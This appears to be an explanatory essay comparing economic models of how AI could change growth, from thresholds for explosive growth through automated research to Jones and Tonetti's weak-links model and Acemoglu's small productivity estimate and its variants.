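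If the economy-wide ratio is 1/3, automating research alone adds little to long-run growth. In Trammell and Korinek's formulas, technology then grows a third as fast as the population when humans do the research, and half as fast as the population when machines do it. With population growth of 1 percent a year, automating research would raise technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Growth could still surge along the way. The Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and this computing capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. In this model, a hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually raise technology tenfold, counting the extra research that higher output pays for. Spread over 30 years, a tenfold rise is 8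 percent growth a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but not explosive.

### Conditions for a singularity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model automated production and automated research in one framework. They distinguish growth that accelerates forever but stays finite (Type I) from output that becomes infinite at a finite date (Type II).

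Full automation of production gives Type I if technology keeps improving, as in the models of the previous section. Full automation of research gives Type II if φ is above zero, even if people still do all the production. (They set λ to one, so φ above zero is the same condition as λ/(1−φ) above one.)

Type II can also happen when machines do only some of the tasks, provided that the elasticity of substitution across tasks is exactly one. If machines do a fraction $\alpha$ of production tasks and a fraction $\xi$ of research tasks, the condition in its simplest form is

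$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\xi}{1-\phi} > 1$$

The first factor arises because better technology raises output, and some of that output becomes new capital, which raises output again. The second measures the strength of automated research. When α, ξ and φ all equal one half, the product of the two factors is 2, and output becomes infinite even though people still do half the tasks.

That example assumes that old ideas make new ones easier to find. If instead 1−φ is 3, which gives the economy-wide ratio of 1/3, then even with every research task automated, machines must do more than two-thirds of production tasks. This is the same arithmetic that gave Erdil and Besiroglu their threshold of 0.68. (The last step of the published proof was wrong. Jones credits Trammell with a correct proof in a note on his own copy, and links to an "elegant" one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

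Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity of substitution across tasks below one is more natural, and under that assumption the result for partial automation disappears. Automating a batch of research tasks then raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, growth can be permanently faster because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, but it remains steady and there is no singularity.

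They also warn that even full automation might not be enough. One possibility, which concerns φ directly, is that good ideas are running out. An AI system may be a better fisherman than a person, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because people need more time to learn what others already know. AI could overcome that part of the problem, but it could not replenish the supply of discoveries left to make.

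Physical limits could also hold back growth. Computers do arithmetic about 100 billion times faster than they did during the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Economic growth did not accelerate as computers got faster. If AI made some essential tasks infinitely productive, the remaining ones would still determine output. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without an explosion in output, unless it also led to ways of speeding up physical work.

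Weak incentives could also slow innovation. An inventor profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it, so if inventions replaced one another instantly, nobody would earn anything from the human work they still required. This depends on people remaining essential to at least one step of the process.

### Feedback between software, hardware and the economy

The argument so far has assumed that each kind of research improves only one thing. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software, which lets the same chips do more. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome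 diminishing returns to ideas, even if no single sector could overcome them alone.

Two sectors are enough to see how this lowers the bar. Let $r_S$ and $r_H$ be the values of λ/(1−φ) in software and hardware, and let $f_S$ and $f_H$ be the shares of research that AI does in each. If the elasticity of substitution across research tasks is one, and better software and better chips both multiply the number of AI researchers, growth explodes when

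$$f_S\,r_S + f_H\,r_H > 1$$

A software ratio of 0.8 is too low for an explosion on its own. But with the semiconductor ratio of 5, automating all software research and only 5 percent of hardware research brings the sum to 0.8 + (0.05 × 5) = 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.

The wider economy adds a third term, because research elsewhere raises output, which provides more money for chips. With a ratio of 1/3, a capital share of 1/3 and 5 percent of that research automated, the term is only 0.025. If AI did all of that research, the term would be 0.5.

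Small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. If half of the progress in semiconductors came from other industries, the hardware ratio would be 2.5 and the two-sector sum would fall to 0.925.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a demanding starting point. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, so much of the disagreement becomes about the speed of automation.

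Forethought, a research organisation, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, if nobody acted to slow it down. It puts them at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, in which AI and robots build more chips. These are judgements rather than results of the model, and they concern AI progress, not GDP.

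Even an explosive process would have to stop eventually. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that each generation of AI takes time to produce the next. Progress can accelerate while that time gets shorter, but probably not after it reaches its minimum. This makes infinite growth at a finite date less likely, though a great deal of growth could still happen before that point.

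### The need for experiments

The main objection is that treating each copy of an AI system as another researcher leaves out what research needs besides thinking. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and hardware research also needs laboratories and factories.

For example, suppose that experiments account for half the cost of research and that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0.5. Unlimited free thinking would then at most double effective research effort. Technology would end up 26 percent more advanced than otherwise if λ/(1−φ) is 1/3, and 2.3 times as advanced if it is 1.2, but growth would not explode in either case. Better software could raise this limit by making experiments cheaper, so it matters whether researchers can run smaller useful experiments as well as more of them.

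The objection also affects the estimate of the ratio, since the same record of progress can put it above or below one depending on how we measure research input. Software's ratio came out above one because efficiency grew faster than the number of researchers. But computing capacity grew faster still. If we use capacity as the input instead, with efficiency doubling every 12 months and capacity every 10, the ratio is 0.83. The total stock of chips is only a rough proxy for the computing power that researchers use, and the true input is presumably some mixture of people and machines.

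Data could be a bottleneck too. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further advances may depend on information that people pick up at work, which accumulates only as fast as the economy produces it. Jones and Tonetti include weak links in their model of research itself, and Korinek and colleagues assume only a small effect from automated research in their 2026 scenarios.

The most direct test so far suggests that AI is not yet close to doing all software research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best effort achieved 15 percent of that method's performance gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A test against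 one invention provides little evidence about the average research project, but this result counts against assuming that AI agents that are good at engineering are already good at research.

Growth models need a broader measure, the share of research tasks that machines can do. Epoch AI has made a start by listing more than sixty tasks in AI research. Its staff used their own judgement to rate how far current systems automate each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

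There is stronger evidence that AI progress itself has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to do tasks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain used data on 13 models to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

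Automated research could produce a jump like this, but so could other causes. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) attributes the jump to two years of ordinary human research that produced results at the same time, followed by a large increase in computing power after OpenAI had struggled to scale up its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

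Two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR, the AI evaluation group where Cotra and Denain work, tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output when answering. None of these series records how much human effort and computing power went into each advance, so they cannot show whether λ/(1−φ) is above or below the threshold.

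## The case for slow acceleration: the tasks that remain with people

Some of the economists who expect growth to rise slowly are deeply impressed by AI. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) describes giving an OpenAI reasoning model a problem from his own research. He had spent a couple of hours that morning solving it on his whiteboard, and the model solved it in five minutes. He thinks AI could do most cognitive work within a decade, and he expects it to change the economy profoundly over the next 25 years. But he has spent his career studying the steady 2 percent growth of the US economy, and he doubts the change will be quick.

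His reason is that the tasks people still do are weak links, which limit the gains from faster computers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that computers can invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and which would have destroyed it even if every other part had been twice as good.

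The same thing happens inside a single job. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, and they earn more. Jones thinks this is because radiologists do a good deal besides reading scans. He also expects AI to spread slowly. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, partly because firms had to redesign their factories and offices to get much out of them.

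The blogger and economist Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, calls this "a fairly standard economist's take". The published essay is tentative and warns that its perspective will probably turn out wrong in many respects. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both of Stanford, have worked out a version that is precise enough to dispute.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and that nothing else in the economy changes. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of GDP, Jones and Tonetti show that GDP rises by a factor of

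$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. With σ at 0.5 the power is one and the factor is simply $1/(1-s)$. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Unlimited output from half the economy would only double GDP.

The case of σ = 0.5 is easy to picture as a production line whose steps follow one another. If one step takes 2 percent of the time and becomes instantaneous, the line speeds up by 2 percent, and no further improvement to that step can help. (Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains from speeding up one part of it.)

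Other values of σ give very different answers:

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One-third of GDP | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of GDP | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour accounts for one-third of GDP, because labour receives two-thirds of income and they count half of that share as cognitive. The software result is small in every column. The result for half the economy ranges from a gain that the US achieves about every nine years to an eightfold increase, so the claim that weak links hold back the gains from cognitive automation depends on the value of σ. If σ is one or more, unlimited output of a single task makes GDP infinite.

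Jones's estimate has moved towards the left of this table. According to Conversable Economist, the published essay puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labour at 19 percent and counts that labour as half of all inputs, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2 in the formula.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so the lawyers and programmers whose work is automated do not take up other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain from automating cognitive labour would be 100 percent rather than 50 with σ at 0.5, and 48 percent rather than 19 with σ at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu assume this kind of movement, which is one reason their figures for partial automation are so much larger. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes years, so the smaller figures are better for the short run and the larger ones for the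 long run.

A 50 percent rise in GDP spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, tripling the present rate. How quickly such gains come depends on how fast machines take over tasks, so Jones and Tonetti first look at how fast this happened in the past.

### Where past growth came from

In their task-based model, a firm hands a task to machines at the moment when a machine and a person cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines and no longer at the pace of people. TFP growth is then

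$$g_{TFP} = g_{base} + s_K\,(g_{machines} - g_{people})$$

The baseline $g_{base}$ combines how fast people get better at their tasks with all other sources of productivity. The second term is machines' lead over people, weighted by capital's share of income, $s_K$.

For US private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate that people's productivity at their tasks grew by at most −0.1 percent a year, and that machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points faster. Capital's share averaged 0.35, so the two estimates together give −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6), or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches measured TFP growth. The near-zero figure for people is less odd than it looks, because official statistics already count better education as extra labour input. The figure therefore reflects only whether a graduate today, without a computer, is better at tasks such as inverting matrices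 or writing essays than a graduate was in 1950. Jones and Tonetti think today's graduate is probably not much better.

They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the historical rate. In that case, 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. Because tasks are complements, improving the machines on a fixed set of tasks makes those tasks cheaper and lowers capital's share of income, so the continued improvement applies to a shrinking part of the economy. In the calculation, capital's share falls almost to zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023.

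The losses are smaller for single industries, in most cases because the experiment starts later. Stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced TFP growth by half in retailing and software, by 57 percent in car manufacturing and by 20 percent in computer manufacturing. The experiment also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti accept is unrealistic.

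If this account is right, growth comes from machines taking on new tasks, and making them better at the tasks they already do adds little. A model that writes code ten times faster than last year's would matter less for GDP than one that can do a job no machine could do before.

### Asking ChatGPT what machines did in 1957

The exercise requires data on the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on every industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports.

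For each industry, they asked for a list of 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period. They then asked, decade by decade, whether machines did each task, and asked for a percentage when the answer was "partly". The automated share is the average over all the tasks. For private business, it rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over a little under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

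Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in their January draft they called it the key weak link in their results. The printed ChatGPT prompt for the car industry refers to the fraction of farms that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the prompt for agriculture. That error is easy to fix, but it is harder to know whether a language model can accurately estimate how much of a retailer's work machines did in 1957, because no independent series exists to check its answers against.

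The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halve the estimated automation rate, machines' lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline rises from about zero to 1.1 percent, which is nearly all of TFP growth. If ChatGPT's estimate were twice the true rate, their main finding about private business would disappear. Changing σ matters less. Stopping automation in 1950 removes 57 percent of later TFP growth with σ at 0.1, and more than all of it with σ at 0.5.

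### Two simulations

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Part of output funds new ideas, which improve machines. The improved machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more ideas. They call this loop a flywheel and simulate it at two speeds.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percent a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

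In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which is faster than the real economy has grown since then. So 2060 is better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve as fast as computers.

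There are three versions of the distant future for each speed. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, growth settles at the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year, using what they call introspection. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If the historical pattern continues, the three futures look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from the 2030s to tell which one the economy was heading for.

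The middle case has a threshold like the ones in models of automated research. Jones and Tonetti define

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_L + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_K\right)$$

where $\theta_L$ and $\theta_K$ are the percentages by which 1 percent more ideas raises the productivity of people and of machines. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. If Φ is below one, growth in income per person settles at $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth. They take λ/(1−φ) to be 1/3, the economy-wide estimate.

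Φ is about 2 in the computer-industry simulation and 0.95 in the historical one. With population growth of 1 percent a year, the formula gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year for the historical simulation. That is already close to explosive growth, so Jones and Tonetti's dispute is over the timing, since the economy would take more than a century to reach that rate.

Because Φ is so close to one, the long run is very hard to predict. If capital's long-run share of income were 38 percent instead of the 36 percent they use, Φ would reach one. In their approximation linking Φ to the automation rate, halving that rate lowers Φ to about 0.6 and long-run growth to between 1 and 2 percent. The next few decades depend much less on Φ, so the slow start is a more reliable result than any the model gives for the next century.

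The numbers changed between drafts. The table compares the Jones and Tonetti draft of January 2026 with the March draft, which is the newest full text, and with the slides that Jones presented in May.

| Result | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people, per year | At least 5 points | At least 3 points | Not given |
| TFP growth lost if automation stops in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% | Not given |
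| GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work | 50% | 18% | Not given |
| Extra income in 2060, historical pattern | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, computer-industry pace | Not given | Nearly 10% | 13% |

The January figure for cognitive work uses a σ of 0.5 and comes from a passage quoted in *The Slow Singularity*, by the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives. The March draft uses 0.3, and this difference seems to explain most of the first three changes. A summary of the authors' February talk at Princeton by the doctoral student Pablo Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives another estimate, that around half of past growth came from automation.

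The January draft also had Φ above one under the historical pattern. Two months later, the value based on the same history was just below one, so there was no explosion in the middle case. Both drafts include a warning that the numbers may change. In every version, though, income in 2060 is no more than a fifth above trend under the historical pattern.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

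Moll and Imas make a narrower claim that doesn't rest on any one simulation. They have no quarrel with forecasts for 2080 or 2100. Their targets are predictions about the next 10 to 15 years, such as the 10 to 15 percent a year that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested, or the 30 percent and more in the essay *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Moll and Imas think that the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. But they argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

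1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research.

Their own baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, which they say would already be massive. This is much faster than the growth in Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation, and closer to the early years of their fast simulation.

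The second assumption matters because GDP growth weights the growth of each good by its share of spending. Suppose that output of automated goods grows 30 percent a year and everything else grows 2 percent. If automated goods receive half of all spending, the economy grows 16 percent. If they become so cheap that they receive only a tenth, it grows 4.8 percent, even though their output still grows 30 percent a year. Moll and Imas say spending could shift toward messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods, for which people want to deal with another person. Jones gives the example of chess between humans, which has never been more popular even though a phone can beat the best human player.

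Computers have followed this path. Their share of US income rose to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as the number of transistors grew enormously.

The fourth assumption has a counterpart in Jones's essay. Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but they may also speed up the risks. If production is a chain, breaking one link does severe damage, so an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could do great harm by hacking the financial system.

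A list of conditions that must all hold can make any outcome look improbable. If five independent conditions each have a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 17 percent, and at 90 percent each it is 59 percent. These five conditions are also not independent. If AI can automate the whole economy quickly, it can probably automate research too, and rich owners of machines would have money to spend and invest.

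Double-digit growth also probably doesn't need all five conditions. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth passes 30 percent without any technological progress if a machine worker is cheap enough, so the fifth condition is unnecessary there. The first two are much harder to do without, and critics of the weak-links model have concentrated on them.

### How long will people be the weak link?

Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay with people for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal, and playing professional sports.

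In a July 2026 post, the blog Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. The blogger, who heard Jones speak and found much of the talk sensible, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The post accepts the structure of the model, and the blogger thinks its equations should give the faster forecast under different assumptions about automation.

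The disagreement is therefore about the automation rate. At the historical pace, people would still do half of their current tasks in about 40 years. Bayesian Investor argues that this pace comes from an era when each machine had to be designed for a single job. About a decade ago, AI began to apply what it learned from one task to another, and the data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. On this view, weak links will remain after 2030, but they will be things like energy supply. The value of σ will then stop mattering for human labour, because labour will no longer be the scarce input.

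The point about the data is a good one, because a trend that ends in 2023 can't show whether it broke in 2024. The forecast for robots has less support. It relies on rapid gains on cognitive benchmarks, an assumption that physical work will follow, and two research papers on robot dexterity. Jones's slides cite a less encouraging precedent, self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race that made them look close.

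Bayesian Investor also says that an expanding industrial empire won't need any of the tasks left to people. That may be true, but GDP could still grow slowly. If people spend most of their income on care, teaching and live sport provided by other people, those services dominate the average growth rate even while factories multiply.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model itself. Nothing in it is specific to AI, he points out, and a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. He suggests several changes:

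- Inventors would aim at the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in the same proportion, but the tasks that hold back output are the ones where an improvement pays best.
- AI could improve AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it has no separate loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.
- AI may change the parameters. If it helps scientists to find and combine earlier work, φ rises, and if it helps them to choose better experiments, λ rises. Jones and Tonetti hold both fixed.
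- Digital workers could multiply with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour directly.
- People and machines often do a task together. In the model a task belongs to one or the other, so a better computer never makes a person better at a human task.

Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Some already exist, such as the separate research sectors in the model by Davidson and colleagues. The digital worker adds less than it seems to, because the Jones and Tonetti model already treats a machine as a perfect substitute for a person at any task the machine can do. The forecast would change if a machine became good at nearly all the remaining tasks at once, which is Bayesian Investor's point.

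The argument about bottlenecks is somewhat persuasive because it follows from Jones's own reasoning that weak links earn high returns. But anyone who could make nursing or teaching much more productive could have earned high returns for decades, and inventors have had little success.

The last item on the list may matter most for the next ten years. In the permanent-weak-links future, growth settles at 0.5 percent a year because Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at human tasks at that rate. If AI tools let electricians and nurses improve by 3 percent a year, growth would settle at 3 percent, even if machines took over none of those tasks.

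Coey was writing about the January draft, which had only the historical simulation. The March draft, which came out less than three weeks after his post, adds the computer-industry case. That case partly answers the complaint about extrapolation, but it still models the future on something that has already happened, and only in one unusual industry.

Other models with weak links produce much faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations from GATE, the institute's model of AI and the economy, in which tasks are also complements. Growth can pass 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent when it does 50 to 70 percent of them. These results contradict the idea that fast growth can't begin until machines take over the last weak links.

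GATE's default σ is about 0.6, twice the value in the March draft, but that is only part of the difference. The speed of automation also matters. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation, if 30 percent of tasks become practically free within five years, growth averages 20 percent a year with σ at 0.6 and still 11 percent with σ at 0.3. At the historical rate of automation, machines would take about 20 years to take over 30 percent of the tasks that people now do. Spread over that period, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be less than 3 percent a year. Jones himself co-authored the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, in which fast enough automation brings growth of 15 percent by 2030 with the weak links still in place.

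## The case for modest gains: Acemoglu's calculation and its variants

The simulations that reach 15 or 20 percent growth all assume that machines take over a large part of human work within a few years. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, doubts that firms will automate that much even in ten years. He reasons that AI can do only some tasks, that only some of those are worth automating, and that automating a task saves only part of its cost. He multiplies these fractions to estimate the overall gain, which is therefore small.

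The argument is strong because anyone who expects larger gains has to say which tasks will get cheaper, and by how much. If AI cuts the cost of the tasks it affects by 14 percent, Acemoglu's average, firms would have to use it for about 70 percent of all economic activity to raise productivity by 10 percent in a decade.

### Hulten's theorem

To get from single tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

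$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{share of GDP affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 10 percent, and those tasks make up 5 percent of GDP, the country can produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources. TFP therefore rises by about 0.5 percent.

This seems to leave out a lot. When a task gets cheaper, firms use more of it, its price falls and some workers move to other jobs. To see why none of that matters for a small change, write GDP as the value of what all the tasks produce, and hold total capital and labour fixed. Growth in output is then

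$$d\ln Y = \sum_i \chi_i \, d\ln y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the output of task $i$ and $\chi_i$ is its share of GDP. In a competitive economy, firms have already spread their workers and machines so that the last hour of work is worth the same in every task. Moving a few people from one task to another therefore gains almost nothing, because the first task loses what the second one gains.

The elasticity of substitution across tasks doesn't appear in the formula. Acemoglu's affected share is 4.6 percent of GDP and his average saving is 14.4 percent, so the product is 0.66 percent. An exact calculation, in which people and capital move freely between tasks, gives 0.67 percent with an elasticity of zero, 0.69 percent with 0.5 and 0.77 percent with 2. Weak links, which are so important to Jones and Tonetti, have practically no effect on a change this small.

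The shortcut is very inaccurate for large changes. If AI cut the cost of half the economy's tasks by 90 percent, the formula would give a gain of 45 percent. The exact gain would be 82 percent with an elasticity of zero, 131 percent with 0.5 and 450 percent with 2.

### The four inputs

Acemoglu first estimates the share of the economy that AI could affect. He uses the work of Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Their ratings cover software that developers might later build on language models, so they already allow for some progress. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. When he weights occupations by their wages, exposed tasks make up 20 percent of the economy.

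He then asks how many of these tasks are worth automating. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Acemoglu applies their figure to every kind of AI. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step", but he had no similar estimate for language models. That leaves 23 percent of 20 percent, or 4.6 percent. In Fortune (2024), he explained the low figure by ruling out work that involves much contact with the physical world, such as construction, and work with a central social element, such as psychiatry.

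Acemoglu takes the cost saving from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT let professionals finish short writing tasks 40 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped customer service staff resolve queries 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. In a third experiment, programmers with an AI tool wrote a simple web server 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves this result out of his main estimate because the tool had trained on just that kind of routine code.

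These are savings on labour only. In the industries where exposed tasks are found, labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs, so the total saving is 14.4 percent. Altogether,

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066$$

or 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years, which Acemoglu converts to 0.064 percentage points a year. Some writers still cite 0.71 percent, a figure from the April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A labour share of 57 percent would account for the difference.

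The result changes little under the alternatives Acemoglu tries. Including the programming experiment raises it to 0.89 percent. If computer vision gets 10 percent cheaper every year, the profitable share rises to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent.

Acemoglu regards 0.66 percent as an upper bound, partly because firms are slow to adopt new technology and have to reorganise before they gain much from it. But his evidence on adoption is weak because it describes 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI.

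### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Acemoglu's other reason is that the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn. He calls a task easy if people can see whether the result is good and a few simple actions determine it, as with boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on the patient's history, and often nobody learns whether the diagnosis was right. AI then has to learn by copying doctors. Without a measure of success, it can't tell the best doctors from the rest, so it performs about as well as the average doctor.

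To sort the exposed tasks, Acemoglu and a research assistant classified a sample of 500 by hand and trained an algorithm to extend their judgements to the other 3,589. About 73 percent came out as easy. For the hard ones he assumes a labour saving of 7 percent, half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer service. The estimate becomes

$$0.033 \times 0.144 + 0.013 \times 0.037 \approx 0.0053$$

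Acemoglu makes clear that the 7 percent is a guess. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes to Anton Korinek the objection that difficulty is a continuum and AI keeps moving up it. Models already pass medical licensing exams, though robots struggle to fold laundry. But this dispute has little effect on the estimate, and the 4.6 percent matters far more. Even if hard tasks saved as much as easy ones, the gain would only go back up to 0.66 percent.

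Higher productivity also attracts investment, so GDP rises by more than TFP. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade. If AI prompts as much investment as earlier automation did, the gain is 1.4 to 1.56 percent. Acemoglu points out that the extra investment comes out of consumption, so GDP then overstates how much better off people are.

### The same formula, ten times the result

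In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's estimate with only one input changed.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
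| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

Exposure has the largest effect, tripling the result. The profitable share multiplies it by 2.2 and the labour saving by 1.5. These figures come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator with adjustable inputs.

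Aghion and Bunel's case is also weakest on exposure. Two of the three studies they cite put it at 18.5 and 19.9 percent. The 60 percent figure comes from the third, which looks at the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks they involve. That study doesn't measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that its figure is similar to the exposed share of GDP.

Their change to the profitable share is much better founded. Svanberg and colleagues' 23 percent applies at current costs, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If the cost of computing keeps falling by 22 percent a year, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years. If the cost halves every year, about 80 percent do. Acemoglu replies that computing is only one of the costs, alongside programming and data, but that suggests total costs will still fall, only more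 slowly.

If exposure is 20 percent and all the other inputs are Aghion and Bunel's, the gain is 2.3 percent over ten years, or a little over 0.2 percentage points a year. This is probably the most defensible version of the calculation based on the evidence from 2024. The result is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of Aghion and Bunel's.

The estimated labour saving has held up reasonably well in later experiments. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews them and reports gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in workplaces. But over 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which supports Acemoglu's worry about extrapolating from such tasks.

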